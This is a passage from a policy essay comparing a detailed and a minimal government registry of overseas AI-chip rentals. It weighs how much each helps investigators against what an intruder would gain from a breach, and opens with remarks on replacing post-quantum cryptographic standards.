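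The new standards may not last either. In November Anthropic shared a separate set of results about the mathematics behind two of them. A group of outside cryptographers concluded that the resulting attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical, but they expected the new attack to improve. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) recommends continuing the move to the new standards, combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and building systems in which each method is quick to replace. Because an intruder could use that last feature to substitute a weak method, any replacement should require the agreement of several people.

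### One registry, two designs

Suppose a government wants to know who rents large numbers of AI chips from data centres abroad. It could build a registry that holds everything an investigator might want, or one that leaves most of the detail with the operators.

| | Rich registry | Sparse registry | What an inspector gives up | What an intruder no longer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Legal name, owners, passport scans | Reference number, operator's name, date of the ownership check and its result | Has to ask the operator who the customer is | Names to target and documents for impersonation |
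| Chips | Exact number, street address and hall | Country and a size band | Can't see moves within a country | Buildings to attack; numbers to match with other stolen files |
| Use | Hourly readings from every chip | One total a year | Can't reconstruct a past training run | Training schedules |
| Evidence | Copies of ownership documents | Hashes of the operator's copies, made with a secret key | Depends on the operator to keep the originals | The documents |
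| Retention | No limit | Two years after the customer leaves, longer if investigators freeze the file | Some old cases | Most former customers |

In November, officials receive a tip that a customer in Indonesia trained a model for a Chinese military contractor in March. With the rich registry, it would take them an afternoon to find the customer, its declared owners and the hall it used. With the sparse one, they would find a few Indonesian entries of about the right size, freeze them and demand the ownership files from the operators, which could take weeks. The hashes show whether an operator has altered its files since the check. An operator could still claim to have lost the files, but that would give officials a good reason to visit.

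An intruder in the rich registry would learn which companies were training large models, where and when, and who owned them. An intruder in the sparse registry would learn roughly how many large customers each operator had in each country, though someone who knew the industry could guess a few of the biggest names. To learn the rest, the intruder would have to break into the operators one at a time. Some operators would be easy targets, but they would hold their customer files under either design.

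Suppose each registry has a 3% chance of a breach each year, and a breach would do $200 million of new damage with the rich design and $10 million with the sparse one. The expected new damage is $6 million a year for the rich registry and $0.3 million for the sparse one, so the rich registry is better only if its extra detail prevents at least $5.7 million more harm each year. Faster searches might prevent that much if officials had many urgent cases, but most export investigations take months anyway.

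The sparse design works badly when the operator is the suspect, because the operator may have written a false ownership file before anyone computed the hash. Officials could keep fuller records on the few operators they have reason to distrust, but those records would need much better protection.
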